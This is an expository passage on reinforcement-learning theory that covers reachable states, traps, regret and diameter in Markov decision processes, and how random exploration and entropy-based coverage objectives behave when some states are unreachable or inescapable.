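# Random exploration as an objective in Markov decision processes: unreachable states, traps and recoverability

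## Markov decision processes, reachable states and traps

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a series of decisions, each of which brings an immediate payoff and affects the situation in which the next one is made. The model came out of operations research in the 1950s and is now the usual setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns how to act by trying actions and observing the results.

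At the start, an agent does not know what its actions lead to, so it has to explore by trying them. It can act at random, or its designer can reward it for visiting all the states about equally often. Both methods work best when the agent can reach every state and leave it again, but many MDPs have states that the agent cannot reach or cannot leave.

### States, actions and policies

An MDP has states, actions for each state, rewards, and transition probabilities. At each step the agent observes its state, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a next state. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s.

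*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The robot has two states, "high" and "low", which describe its battery level. In both states it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and in the low state it can also recharge. Searching in the low state leaves the battery low with probability β and drains it completely with probability 1 − β. If the battery drains, somebody has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3, and the next state is "high".

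The next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. This is the Markov property, and whoever defines the states has to make sure it holds. If the robot's battery wears out with age, for example, the state has to include the battery's age.

A policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The uniform random policy chooses among the available actions with equal probability. Under this policy, the can-collecting robot would search half the time when its battery is high, and would search, wait and recharge a third of the time each when it is low.

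### Adding up rewards

Rewards arrive at different times, so a policy's value depends on how one adds them up. Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. A reward of 1 at every step forever then has a total value of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ = 0.9.

The alternative is to look at the long-run average. The gain of a policy π from a state s is the average reward per step in the limit:

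g(π, s) = lim (N → ∞) of (1/N) × E[r1 + r2 + … + rN]

The optimal gain of a state, written g\*(s), is the highest gain that any policy achieves from that state. Rewards over a finite period do not affect gain. A robot that wastes its first thousand steps and then collects one can per step forever has a gain of 1, the same as a robot that collects one can per step from the start.

Regret puts the waste back in. It is the reward that a learner loses compared with a reference policy, usually the optimal one, started from the same state. In the average-reward setting the usual formula is

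regret after N steps = N × g\*(s) − reward collected in N steps

If the best policy earns 1 per step and a learner has collected 940 after 1,000 steps, its regret is 60. Theorists care about how regret grows with the number of steps, N. If it grows more slowly than N, the learner's average reward approaches the optimum. If it grows in proportion to N (linear regret), the learner keeps falling short of the optimum by a fixed average amount per step.

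### Distance and resets

How much reward an agent loses from a bad choice depends partly on how long it takes to get back. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed measuring this with the diameter of an MDP. The diameter D is the longest expected travel time from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair. For example, four rooms in a ring, joined by one-way doors that all lead the same way around, have a diameter of 3, because the agent must go through three doors to reach the room just behind it.

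Intuitively, an experiment may take a learner into a "bad part" of the MDP from which it needs about D steps to return to a good part, so a single experiment can add about D to the regret. The regret bound that Auer and colleagues prove for their algorithm, UCRL2, therefore grows in proportion to D. If some state cannot be reached from another, D is infinite and the bound is vacuous.

A reset is an outside intervention that returns the agent to its starting state. In the pole-balancing task, where the agent moves a cart to keep a hinged pole from falling over, the experimenter or the simulator puts the pole upright after every failure. Resets divide the agent's experience into episodes, and a fallen pole does the agent no harm beyond the episode in which it fell.

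### How far an agent can undo a mistake

Theorists classify MDPs by which states the agent can reach from which other states. Three of these classes can be ordered by how much harm a mistake can do.

In a communicating MDP, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. An office in which every door opens from both sides is an example. The agent can recover from any mistake, losing only time. The optimal gain is the same from every state, because the agent can first walk to wherever the reward is highest, and the walk does not affect the long-run average. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) points out that an MDP is communicating exactly when its diameter is finite. The definition requires only that a suitable policy exists for each pair of states, so a communicating MDP can still have a policy that stays in one room forever.

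A weakly communicating MDP has one closed set of mutually reachable states, plus states that every policy leaves for good. For example, a robot might start in a packing crate. Once out, it can go anywhere in the office, but no action puts it back in the crate. The diameter is infinite because the robot cannot return to the crate, but the optimal gain is the same from every state. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, group this class with communicating MDPs as those in which an agent can always undo its mistakes, leaving aside what happens in states it only passes through temporarily. If the crate held a one-off reward and the robot left without it, the robot could never collect that reward, but the loss would not affect its average reward over infinitely many steps. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), formalizes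 this ability to recover as an assumption called recoverability.

The multichain MDP is the general case. The process may end up staying permanently in one of several regions whose long-run rewards may differ, so the optimal gain can depend on where the agent is. Yu and Heidt give the example of an agent that goes down a steep slope and cannot climb back. They regard such irreversibility as pervasive in real systems, and treat any problem with effectively irrevocable decisions as multichain.

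*Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) defines the classes so that every weakly communicating MDP is also multichain. Therefore, only multichain MDPs that are not weakly communicating can be dangerous, though not all of them are. The classes depend on which transitions are possible, not on the rewards in each region or where the agent starts. For example, an MDP with two inescapable regions that give equally good rewards is multichain but not dangerous.

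### Unreachable, absorbing, trap

For single states the useful words are "unreachable", "absorbing" and "trap", and it is easy to run them together.

A state is unreachable if no policy can enter it from the agent's starting state. Models usually contain such states because the designer defined the state space more broadly than the dynamics allow. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) uses the example of Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The usual state space contains every combination of a position between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity between −0.07 and 0.07. But the track ends at −1.2, and the car can arrive there only while moving left or standing still, so it never has a rightward velocity at that position.

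Whether a state is reachable depends on where play starts. In the video game Breakout, which Fruit and colleagues also discuss, a brick wall with a hole in its middle is a valid state, and a game could begin from it, but play that begins from a solid wall never reaches it.

An absorbing state is one that the agent, once in it, never leaves, whatever it does. Nothing in this definition makes the state bad. Sutton and Barto's chapter represents the end of an episode, won or lost, as an absorbing state that pays zero. Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, describe an MDP with two states in which state 2 is absorbing and pays 1 at every step, while state 1 pays only 1 − α. Absorption is the best thing that can happen to this agent. (They offer the MDP as a weakly communicating one. Strictly it is not, because one of the actions in state 1 keeps the agent there with certainty, so a policy can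 stay in state 1 forever. It is a multichain MDP with the same optimal gain from both states.)

A trap is a state or set of states that the agent cannot leave and from which the optimal gain is lower than it was before entry. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, "once reached, forces a linear lower bound on regret". In Kosoy's example, an agent receives a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a second state and receives 0 forever.

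An agent in a trap may still be able to move between states. *TW-CRL* (2025), a paper on learning reward functions, defines trap states as a set of non-goal states from which every action leads back into the set. Its example is a robot that accidentally pushes an object off a table. The robot can still move its arm freely, and so pass through many different states, but it can't complete the task from any of them. This definition is based on goals, whereas Kosoy's is based on reward, and the two agree when the reward comes from reaching the goal.

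### A six-state example

Six states are enough to illustrate all of these cases. The agent starts in s0 and has two deterministic actions, "forward" and "side".

| State | "forward" | "side" | Optimal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 (start) | to s1, pays 0 | to T, pays 0 | 1 |
| s1 | to s2, pays 0 | to T, pays 0 | 1 |
| s2 | to s3, pays 0 | to T, pays 0 | 1 |
| s3 | to s0, pays 0 | stays, pays 1 | 1 |
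| T | stays, pays 0 | stays, pays 0 | 0 |
| U | to s0, pays 0 | to s0, pays 0 | 1 |

The optimal gain from s0 is 1. To achieve it, the agent goes forward three times to reach s3 and chooses "side" from then on. Its total reward after N steps is N − 3, so its average reward is (N − 3)/N, which tends to 1 as N grows. No policy does better, because no step gives a reward above 1. The optimal gain is also 1 from s1, s2, s3 and U, since only the number of steps needed to reach s3 changes. From T, the optimal gain is 0, because every action from then on gives a reward of 0.

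U is unreachable because no action leads to it. T is absorbing, and it is also a trap because entering it reduces the optimal gain from 1 to 0. The state s3 is neither absorbing nor a trap, because the agent can stay there indefinitely but can also leave by taking "forward".

An agent in s3 that goes forward by accident spends four steps without reward, one to leave s3 and three to return. This adds 4 to its regret, however long it runs. An agent in s0 that goes to the side has a regret of N after N steps. The optimal policy has a regret of 3 when it starts in s0, because it takes three unrewarded steps to reach s3. An agent that started in T would have a regret of 0, because regret is measured against the best it could have done from there.

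The optimal gains also provide a test for single actions. In the theory that Yu and Heidt set out, g\* satisfies

g\*(s) = max over actions a of the sum over s′ of p(s′ | s, a) × g\*(s′)

An action that attains this maximum loses nothing in the long run. Only "forward" attains it in s0, s1 and s2. Both actions attain it in s3, although one wastes four steps. Kosoy identifies the actions that do not enter traps by taking the limit of normalised discounted value as γ approaches 1, which gives the same set of actions in a finite MDP.

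With γ well below 1, entering the trap can become optimal. The best discounted value from s0 is γ³/(1 − γ), which is 7.29 for γ = 0.9 but only 0.25 for γ = 0.5. If the step from s0 into T gave a one-time reward of 1, an agent with γ = 0.5 would maximize its discounted value by taking that step and ending up in the trap. The one-time reward would have no effect on gain.

The diameter of the example is infinite for two separate reasons: no policy gets from T to any other state, and no policy gets from any other state to U. Without T and the "side" actions that lead to it, the MDP consists of the loop from s0 to s3 and the state U, which every policy leaves permanently. This MDP is weakly communicating and its optimal gain is 1 from every state, but U keeps the diameter infinite. Removing U as well makes the MDP communicating, with a diameter of 3. If T stays, the MDP is not weakly communicating,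 with or without U.

An infinite diameter therefore does not distinguish U, which is harmless to the agent, from T, which can trap it permanently. The class of the MDP does not reliably distinguish them either. Fruit and colleagues note that when designers include states that cannot occur, they implicitly define a multichain MDP, in which each of these states leads only to itself. If U led to itself instead of to s0, the example without T would become multichain, but nothing would change for an agent that starts in s0.

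### Two senses of random exploration

"Random exploration" can mean a way of acting in which the agent takes random actions all or some of the time. Under the uniform random policy, the agent always picks uniformly at random among the available actions. A milder and very common form is ε-exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. In the six-state example, an agent that starts from s0 and follows the uniform random policy reaches T after 16/7 steps on average (about 2.3).

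Exploration can also be scored directly, using a coverage objective that rewards an agent for spreading its visits over the state space. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026) uses no external rewards and seeks the policy whose visits to state-action pairs have the highest entropy, a measure of evenness that is largest when all the frequencies are equal. In *From Relative Entropy to Minimax*, Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026) combine several coverage objectives into one family. The designer can give some state-action pairs more weight than others, and a single parameter shifts the emphasis from average coverage towards the least-visited pair.

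An agent can do well by this standard without acting randomly. In the six-state example, a policy that always goes forward spends a quarter of its time in each of s0, s1, s2 and s3.

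## What random exploration promises and when it works

An agent that acts at random will eventually try every action in every state if it can keep returning to all of them. Some of the oldest guarantees in reinforcement learning depend on this fact.

### Trying every action without end

The best-known of these guarantees concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. Q-learning keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The number estimates the total discounted reward that the agent will collect if it takes a in s and acts optimally from then on. Whenever the agent takes a in s, receives a reward r and lands in s′, the algorithm moves the entry part of the way towards the new evidence:

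new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max over actions b of Q(s′, b))

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves. The last term uses the value of the best action available in s′, whichever action the agent takes next. The agent can therefore act at random and still learn the values of optimal behaviour.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the whole table converges to the correct values with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, the learning rates shrink at a suitable speed (such as 1/n on the nth trial of a state-action pair), and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely many times. They accept that the last condition may seem strong, but argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one when outcomes are random. For example, suppose an action gives a reward of 100 with probability 1% and otherwise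 gives nothing. After 100 tries, the agent still has a 37% chance of having seen only zeros, and no finite number of tries brings that chance to zero.

Uniformly random actions meet this condition in any communicating MDP, as Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) show in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*. They suppose that the agent visits only some of the states infinitely often. Because the MDP is communicating, some action leads with positive probability from one of these states to a state outside the group. A random agent takes this action infinitely often, so it also enters the outside state infinitely often, which contradicts the supposition.

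The same argument covers ε-exploration, even if ε shrinks to c/n on the nth visit to a state, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent still takes every action infinitely often while its behaviour approaches the optimum. An agent that always takes the action that currently looks best has no such guarantee.

In the six-state example, the argument fails because no action leads out of T. A random agent visits the other reachable states a few times and then stays in T forever, so most of its table never converges. Without T and the "side" actions that lead to it, the argument holds for s0 to s3, and only the entries for U keep their initial values.

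Exploration can also change which action is best while the agent is exploring. Singh and colleagues give an example with three states in which one action has a slightly higher value than another (75.8 against 74.9) if the agent never explores. If it explores half the time, the order reverses (58.6 against 58.8), because the first action leads to a state where a random choice can lose a lot of reward. Q-learning's values leave out this loss because its update uses the value of the best next action, even when the agent takes a different one. A related algorithm, SARSA, updates from the action the agent actually takes next, so it learns to avoid states where exploring is dangerous.

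### Covering time

A guarantee that something happens "infinitely often" is not much help to someone who can take only a limited number of steps. Zhang, Tang and Yao (2016) make this complaint about convergence guarantees in general in *Success Probability of Exploration*, and propose calculating the probability that a given exploration strategy produces a good policy within a given number of steps.

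An older measure is covering time, which some papers call covering length. This is the number of steps after which an agent has at least a 1/2 chance of having tried every action in every state, whatever state and action it starts with. Take, for example, the loop from s0 to s3, without U, T or the "side" actions that lead to T. The agent has a choice only in s3, where it can stay or go forward, and it must do both to cover everything. If it starts from s0 and chooses at random, it has a 44% chance of having covered everything after 7 steps and a 72% chance after 8. It takes less time from the other starting points, so the covering time is 8. With T in the model the covering time is infinite, because an agent that starts in T covers nothing else.

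*Learning Rates for Q-learning* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) shows that the number of steps Q-learning needs grows at most polynomially with the covering time L if the learning rate on the nth trial is 1/n^ω, with ω between 1/2 and 1. For ω = 3/4, the bound grows roughly as L^(13/3). Q-learning also converges with a rate of 1/n, but its convergence time can then grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ).

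So random exploration is efficient enough if its covering time is not too long. Liu and Brunskill (2018), in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, looked for properties of an MDP that ensure this. Their agent acts uniformly at random for a fixed number of steps and then switches to the actions with the highest Q-values. They assume that the MDP is irreducible, meaning that the random walk can reach every state from every other. Since a uniform random policy gives every action a positive probability, this is equivalent to assuming that the MDP is communicating.

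Their bound depends on two properties of the random walk. The first is its stationary distribution φ, where φ(s) is the long-run share of time the walk spends in state s. If φ(s) is tiny, the agent will rarely see s.

The second is λ, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the walk's graph Laplacian. The Laplacian is the matrix

I − (Φ^(1/2) P Φ^(−1/2) + Φ^(−1/2) Pᵀ Φ^(1/2)) / 2

where I is the identity matrix, P contains the walk's transition probabilities, Pᵀ is its transpose, and Φ has the values φ(s) on its diagonal. Intuitively, λ measures bottlenecks. Split the states into two groups and take the share of all steps that cross from the first group to the second. Divide it by the share of time that the walk spends in the less-visited group. The smallest value of this ratio, over all possible splits, is the Cheeger constant h. Two large rooms with one narrow door between them have a small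 h. λ is never below h²/2, and it is small whenever h is small.

With S states and A actions, the covering time of the random walk is at most

8A × ln(4SA) × (2 ln(2/φmin) / ln(2/(2 − λ)) + 1) × (sum over s of 1/φ(s))

where φmin is the smallest φ(s). In the loop from s0 to s3, the walk spends 2/5 of its time in s3 and 1/5 in each of the other states, and λ is about 0.69. The bound comes to about 11,500 steps, although the true covering time is 8. It is therefore useless as a forecast for a small problem, but it does show how covering time grows as problems get larger.

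The bound implies that Q-learning with random exploration is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) if 1/φmin and 1/λ are both polynomial in the parameters of the MDP. That is, with high probability, the agent acts near-optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Liu and Brunskill describe other MDPs that are easy to explore, such as those in which all the actions in a state have similar effects.

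Many standard test problems have a favourable φmin because their moves are reversible. In most grid worlds, where an agent walks between neighbouring cells, every move has an opposite that undoes it with the same probability. Liu and Brunskill call this property "locally symmetric actions". The random walk then behaves like a walk on an undirected graph, and 1/φmin grows no faster than S × A. Liu and Brunskill argue that the video game Pong also approximately has this property if the state is described only by the angle at which the ball last reached the agent's paddle. This may explain why ε-exploration works well in Pong, but the explanation is only suggestive because the description leaves out the ball's speed and the edges of the field.

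If the MDP is not irreducible, φmin can be zero and the bound infinite. In a footnote, Liu and Brunskill respond that only the strongly connected component containing the agent (the states it can reach and return from) matters for exploration. This is reasonable for a state like U, which the agent never enters, but much less reassuring for T. Once the agent is in T, its component is T alone, so by this standard it has explored everything that matters once it has tried both actions there.

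### The key-lock chain

Random exploration can be slow even when every state is reachable. The standard example is the key-lock chain, or combination lock. Its states s0, s1, …, sn form a line, and the agent starts at s0. In each state, one action leads to the next state and the other leads back to s0. The only reward comes from the last step.

To reach the end, the agent has to choose the right action n times in a row. If it chooses at random, each attempt succeeds with probability

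(1/2) × (1/2) × … × (1/2) = 2^(−n)

An attempt ends at the first wrong action, so most attempts are short, but the expected number of steps until the first success is still 2^(n+1) − 2.

| Length n | Chance per attempt | Expected steps, random | Steps if the agent knows the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 14 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 2,046 | 10 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | about 2.1 million | 20 |
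| 50 | about 1 in 10^15 | about 2.3 × 10^15 | 50 |

The chain is communicating, and its diameter is only n if the agent can also return from sn to s0, but a random walk does not take the fastest routes. The problem is visible in the stationary distribution, where the walk spends half its time in s0, a quarter in s1, and only 2^(−n) in sn. One of Liu and Brunskill's two conditions therefore fails.

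Acting randomly only some of the time can make things worse. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the agent's current estimates happen to favour going back. It then moves forward with probability 0.05 at each step, and an attempt on a chain of length 10 has about a one in ten trillion chance of success. If the estimates favoured going forward, the chance would be 60%, but the agent gets no reward from which to learn the right direction until it first succeeds. Langford's *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* gives the general result that, in some MDPs, this kind of exploration needs a number of exploratory steps that grows like A^S, where A is the number of actions and S is the number of states.

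Other algorithms avoid this exponential growth by keeping track of what they have tried. E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit) builds a model of the environment from its observations and uses it to decide whether to explore further or collect reward. Langford reports that E3 needs a number of exploratory steps roughly proportional to S²A, and that another algorithm, Delayed Q-learning, needs roughly SA. On the chain, an agent using one of these algorithms can return to the furthest state it knows and try something new there, instead of relying on chance to reach that state again.

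The video game Montezuma's Revenge has a similar structure. The player must get through a series of hazardous rooms, and each death sends the player back to the start. Liu and Brunskill offer this as a reason agents that rely on ε-exploration do so badly at the game. Pong also restarts play after a point, but the restarts are spread more evenly over the state space, so they do not create a chain.

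A wrong action in the key-lock chain sends the agent back to s0, so it loses only time and can try again any number of times. The six-state example is in effect a chain of length 3 whose wrong actions lead to T instead of s0. The random agent again has a 1 in 8 chance of reaching s3, but it gets only one attempt.

### Coverage as an objective

On a long chain, an agent that acts randomly rarely visits most states. A designer can instead score the agent on its coverage and let it learn whatever behaviour scores well.

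The usual reason for making random exploration the objective is that the reward is not known yet. Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli (2020), in *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*, compare the agent to an infant that explores its surroundings almost exhaustively before it has any particular task. An agent that has learned to go everywhere has a good starting point for reaching any goal set later, and it will find rewards that occur in only a few places. In their experiments, starting a standard reward-based algorithm from exploration policies helped it considerably on several difficult simulated control tasks. The data collected during exploration can also help to build a model of the environment.

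The most common measure of even coverage is entropy. If d(s) is the share of the agent's visits that go to state s, then

H(d) = − (sum over s of d(s) × log d(s))

A state with d(s) = 0 contributes nothing. If the agent spends all its time in one state, the entropy is 0. If it divides its time equally among k states, the entropy is log k, the highest value possible for k states. (The figures below use natural logarithms.)

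Researchers calculate the shares d(s) in different ways. Below, pₜ(s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t. The last column gives the entropy for the policy that always goes forward in the six-state example.

| Form | Share of visits, d(s) | Entropy of "always forward" |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted | (1 − γ) × sum over t = 0, 1, 2, … of γ^t × pₜ(s) | 1.137 if γ = 0.5; 1.379 if γ = 0.9 |
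| Finite horizon | (1/T) × sum over t = 1, …, T of pₜ(s) | 0.693 if T = 2; 1.386 if T = 4 |
| Long-run | limit of the finite-horizon share as T → ∞ | 1.386 |

(In the table, T is a number of steps, not the trap.)

*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) uses the discounted form. The paper prints the sum as starting from t = 1, but its closed formula for d implies a start from t = 0, which is needed for the shares to add up to 1. Discounting gives early visits more weight, so the perfectly regular walk around the loop scores less than log 4 ≈ 1.386. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* argues against discounting because a discount factor γ limits the agent's outlook to roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, whereas an explorer should also consider states further away.

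Mutti and colleagues use the finite-horizon form and treat the horizon as a design choice. A long horizon allows the agent to cover more of the state space, while a short one favours policies that spread out quickly.

### Why random actions do not give even visits

A uniform random policy chooses each action with equal probability, but how often the agent visits a state depends on where those actions lead. In the long run, a random walk visits all states equally only if the probabilities of moving into each state, from every state including itself, sum to 1. In the loop from s0 to s3, they sum to 1.5 for s3, which the agent can enter from s2 or re-enter by staying there, and to 0.5 for s0. As a result, the random agent spends twice as much time in s3 as in any other state.

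In the key-lock chain the difference is much larger. The entropy of the random walk never exceeds 2 × log 2 ≈ 1.386, the entropy of an even spread over four states, however long the chain is. A policy that always goes forward, and returns to s0 from the end, visits all n + 1 states equally often. On a chain with 21 states, its entropy is log 21 ≈ 3.04.

To cover an environment evenly, a policy may therefore have to favour some actions strongly. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* describes a grid world with a cliff along one side, where stepping off sends the agent back to the start. The policy that covers this grid most evenly is "highly non-uniform", because the agent has to steer away from the edge to keep exploring.

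### Computing the most even policy

Finding the policy with the highest entropy is harder than finding one that maximizes an ordinary reward, which is fixed in advance for each state. How much a visit to a state adds to the entropy depends on how often the agent already goes there, and so on the policy itself.

Hazan and colleagues deal with this by alternating between measuring and planning. Their algorithm estimates how often the current policy visits each state and gives less visited states higher rewards. It then finds a policy that does well on these rewards and adds it to a mixture of the policies found so far. At the start of each run, the agent picks one policy from the mixture at random and follows it throughout.

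If the agent mixes two policies by picking one at the start, its expected visits are the weighted average of the visits under each policy. Averaging the policies' action probabilities in each state does not have this effect, and it can spread visits less evenly than either policy alone. Hazan and colleagues work with visit shares instead of action probabilities, which makes the problem convex, so the algorithm cannot get stuck in an inferior local optimum. They prove that the mixture gets within any chosen distance of the maximum entropy in a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to the number of states.

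This method still has to re-estimate the visit shares in every round. Mutti and colleagues avoid estimating them directly by measuring the distances between visited states. If each sampled state is far from its nearest neighbours, the samples are well spread out and the entropy is high. This also works when positions and speeds vary continuously and the agent never visits exactly the same state twice.

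*Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026) removes the repeated trial runs for environments without random transitions. Its algorithm, EVE, calculates the visit shares from two eigenvectors of a matrix that combines the transition probabilities, a reference policy and the rewards for rarely visited state-action pairs. One eigenvector describes where the agent can go from a given pair, and the other describes how it could have got there. Multiplying their entries for that pair gives its share of visits.

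The rewards depend on these eigenvectors, so EVE adjusts its estimates repeatedly until the two are consistent. The calculation penalizes departures from the reference policy. EVE removes this penalty by using each solution as the reference policy for the next round. In the cliff world, EVE came close to the highest conceivable entropy and needed fewer iterations than the algorithm of Hazan and colleagues. EVE needs a model of the transitions, including which state-action pairs lead into each pair, so an agent in an unknown environment would first have to learn one.

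### Other ways to score coverage

Entropy treats all states alike and penalizes neglect only mildly. If an agent never visits one of 100 states and divides its time equally among the rest, its entropy is log 99 instead of log 100, a loss of about 0.01. Hazan and colleagues mention an alternative that compares the visits with a target distribution Q by minimizing the average of log(1/d(s)) over states drawn from Q, where d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s. This penalty grows without limit as d(s) approaches zero for any state with positive probability under Q, so it pushes the agent harder towards neglected states.

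The family of objectives that Gu and colleagues proposed in 2026 makes the strength of this push adjustable. Each state-action pair has a positive weight μ, and the parameter ρ is a number of at least 1. For ρ above 1, the score is

U(d) = sum over all pairs of (μ^ρ / (1 − ρ)) × d^(1 − ρ)

and for ρ = 1 it is the sum of μ × log d. In both cases, a small increase in the visits to a pair improves the score at a rate of (μ/d)^ρ. Suppose two pairs have equal weights, and the agent spends 10% of its time on one and 1% on the other. An extra visit to the neglected pair is worth 10 times as much if ρ = 1, 100 times as much if ρ = 2, and 100,000 times as much if ρ = 5.

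Several earlier objectives are special cases of this one. With ρ = 1, the best policy's visits match the weights as closely as possible in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. With ρ = 2 and suitable weights, the best policy minimizes the average error in the agent's estimates of the transition probabilities, which is useful for exploring to build a model. As ρ grows, the objective comes to depend only on the pair worst covered relative to its weight.

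To optimize the score, Gu and colleagues use the rate (μ/d)^ρ as a temporary reward, find the best policy for it, run that policy for a while and then update the visit counts. They prove that after t steps the shortfall from the best possible score shrinks roughly as t^(−1/3). The proof assumes that the transition probabilities are known and that every policy considered visits each pair at least a small fixed fraction of the time. No policy can do this if the model contains an unreachable state.

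### The assumption that excludes traps

Most of this work assumes that the agent cannot get stuck. Singh and colleagues assume a communicating MDP because effective learning usually requires visiting every state many times. Mutti and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the process is ergodic under every policy. Ergodicity usually means that the agent can get from any state to any other whichever policy it follows, and that the probability of finding it in a given state settles to a value that does not depend on where it started. They call this assumption common and make it to "exclude the presence of unsafe behaviors or dangerous states".

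Gu and colleagues also assume that every stationary policy (one that does not change over time) produces an ergodic process with a single stationary distribution. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* assumes deterministic transitions that are irreducible and aperiodic (the agent is not confined to visiting states in a fixed cycle). The cliff states in its test environment are not absorbing, although the paper describes them that way, because falling off returns the agent to the start.

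Requiring ergodicity under every policy excludes much more than traps. It excludes even the harmless loop from s0 to s3, because an agent that always stays in s3 never returns to s0. It also excludes any office in which a robot can choose to stand still. A weaker assumption would require only that each policy lead to the same long-run visit shares from every starting state. This would allow the loop but still exclude traps, because a policy that did well outside a trap would have to do equally well from inside it, so entering the trap could not lower the optimal gain.

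The discounted entropy that Hazan and colleagues use needs no such assumption. Discounted visit shares exist in every MDP, with or without traps, so a designer can apply the score to the unmodified six-state example. The score does not measure reward or whether the agent can leave a state, and it counts time in T the same way as time in s1.

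## How unreachable states distort coverage scores and mislead learners

A coverage score compares the agent's visits with a list of states, and the designer usually writes this list without knowing which states the agent can reach. Any listed state the agent cannot reach lowers its score, however well it explores. Unreachable states also mislead learning algorithms that assume the best about whatever they have not yet tried.

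### Where unreachable states come from

Designers often describe a state by several variables and then list every combination of their values. In the Taxi task, a standard test problem, a taxi on a grid of 25 squares picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. The passenger is at one of four stops or in the taxi, and the destination is one of the four stops, so there are 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 combinations. Fruit and colleagues report that 100 of these cannot be reached from any possible starting state. This matches the number of combinations in which the passenger is waiting at the destination (25 × 4), which do not occur because the task ends on delivery.

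In Mountain Car, the unreachable states are harder to identify. The car cannot be moving right at the left end of the track, so its rightward speed at any later position is at most what it would reach by accelerating as hard as it can from a standstill at the left end. States with higher rightward speeds are unreachable, and there may be other unreachable states. In Breakout, the designer would have to work out which patterns of missing bricks the ball can produce.

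Removing unreachable states by hand takes a lot of knowledge about the environment. If the designer removes a reachable state by mistake, the agent may be unable to learn the optimal policy. If an unreachable state remains, the diameter of the decision process is infinite.

### What one unreachable state does to each score

Removing T and the "side" actions that lead to it from the six-state example isolates the effect of U. Five states remain: U and the four states in the loop, s0 to s3. The table compares three policies that start in s0. "Settle" means going forward to s3 and staying there. The figures in every row except the first use long-run shares of visits.

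| Score | Always forward | Uniform random | Settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| States visited at least once | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Lowest share of visits, with U | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest share of visits, without U | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Divergence from uniform, with U | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Divergence from uniform, without U | 0 | 0.05 | infinite |
| Entropy, with or without U | 1.386 | 1.332 | 0 |

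If a state is unreachable, no policy can visit every state. A program that explores until it has seen every state on the list would never stop, and a reader could not tell from its score of 4 out of 5 whether the fifth state was unreachable or just hard to find.

Worst-case coverage scores a policy by its least-visited state. Without U, it ranks "always forward" first and "settle" last. Adding U, which no policy can reach, gives every policy a score of 0, so the score can no longer rank them.

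The divergence in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution u to the agent's visits d:

KL(u ‖ d) = sum over s of u(s) × log(u(s)/d(s))

KL(u ‖ d) is infinite for every policy because its term for U divides by zero. The reverse divergence, KL(d ‖ u), is finite because it weights each state by its share of visits, and U's share is 0. It equals log 5 minus the entropy, so it ranks policies exactly as entropy does.

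Entropy is the only score in the table that U leaves unchanged, so it still ranks the policies correctly. But its nominal maximum rises from log 4 ≈ 1.386 to log 5 ≈ 1.609, which no policy can reach, and a perfect explorer gets only 86% of it. In general, if the agent can reach k of n states, its entropy is at least log(n/k) below the nominal maximum. In Taxi this gap is log(500/400) ≈ 0.223, as in the example, because a fifth of the states are unreachable in both. An entropy of log 400 in a model with 500 states could come from an agent that covers every state it can reach, or from one that neglects 100 states it could have visited. One way to avoid this ambiguity is to count only "significant" states, those that some policy reaches with at least a minimum probability.

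Gu and colleagues' family of scores has the same problem as the divergence. A pair with no visits contributes minus infinity whatever the value of ρ, and all the weights must be positive, so the designer cannot exclude U by giving it a weight of zero. Their algorithm replaces visit counts of zero with a small positive number. If the score did the same, U would add the same penalty to every policy's score, and the scores that sum over states could rank policies again. Worst-case coverage still could not rank them, because U would remain the worst-covered state under every policy.

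With this replacement, the temporary reward for visiting U keeps growing throughout the run. This is harmless if the algorithm is given the transition probabilities, as Gu and colleagues assume, because it can then calculate that no policy will ever collect the reward. A learner that has to discover the transitions cannot calculate this.

### Why optimistic learners keep looking for a way in

Many learning algorithms follow the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. They act as if the most favourable possibility consistent with the data were true. The standard example is UCRL2, by Auer and colleagues, which later papers often call UCRL.

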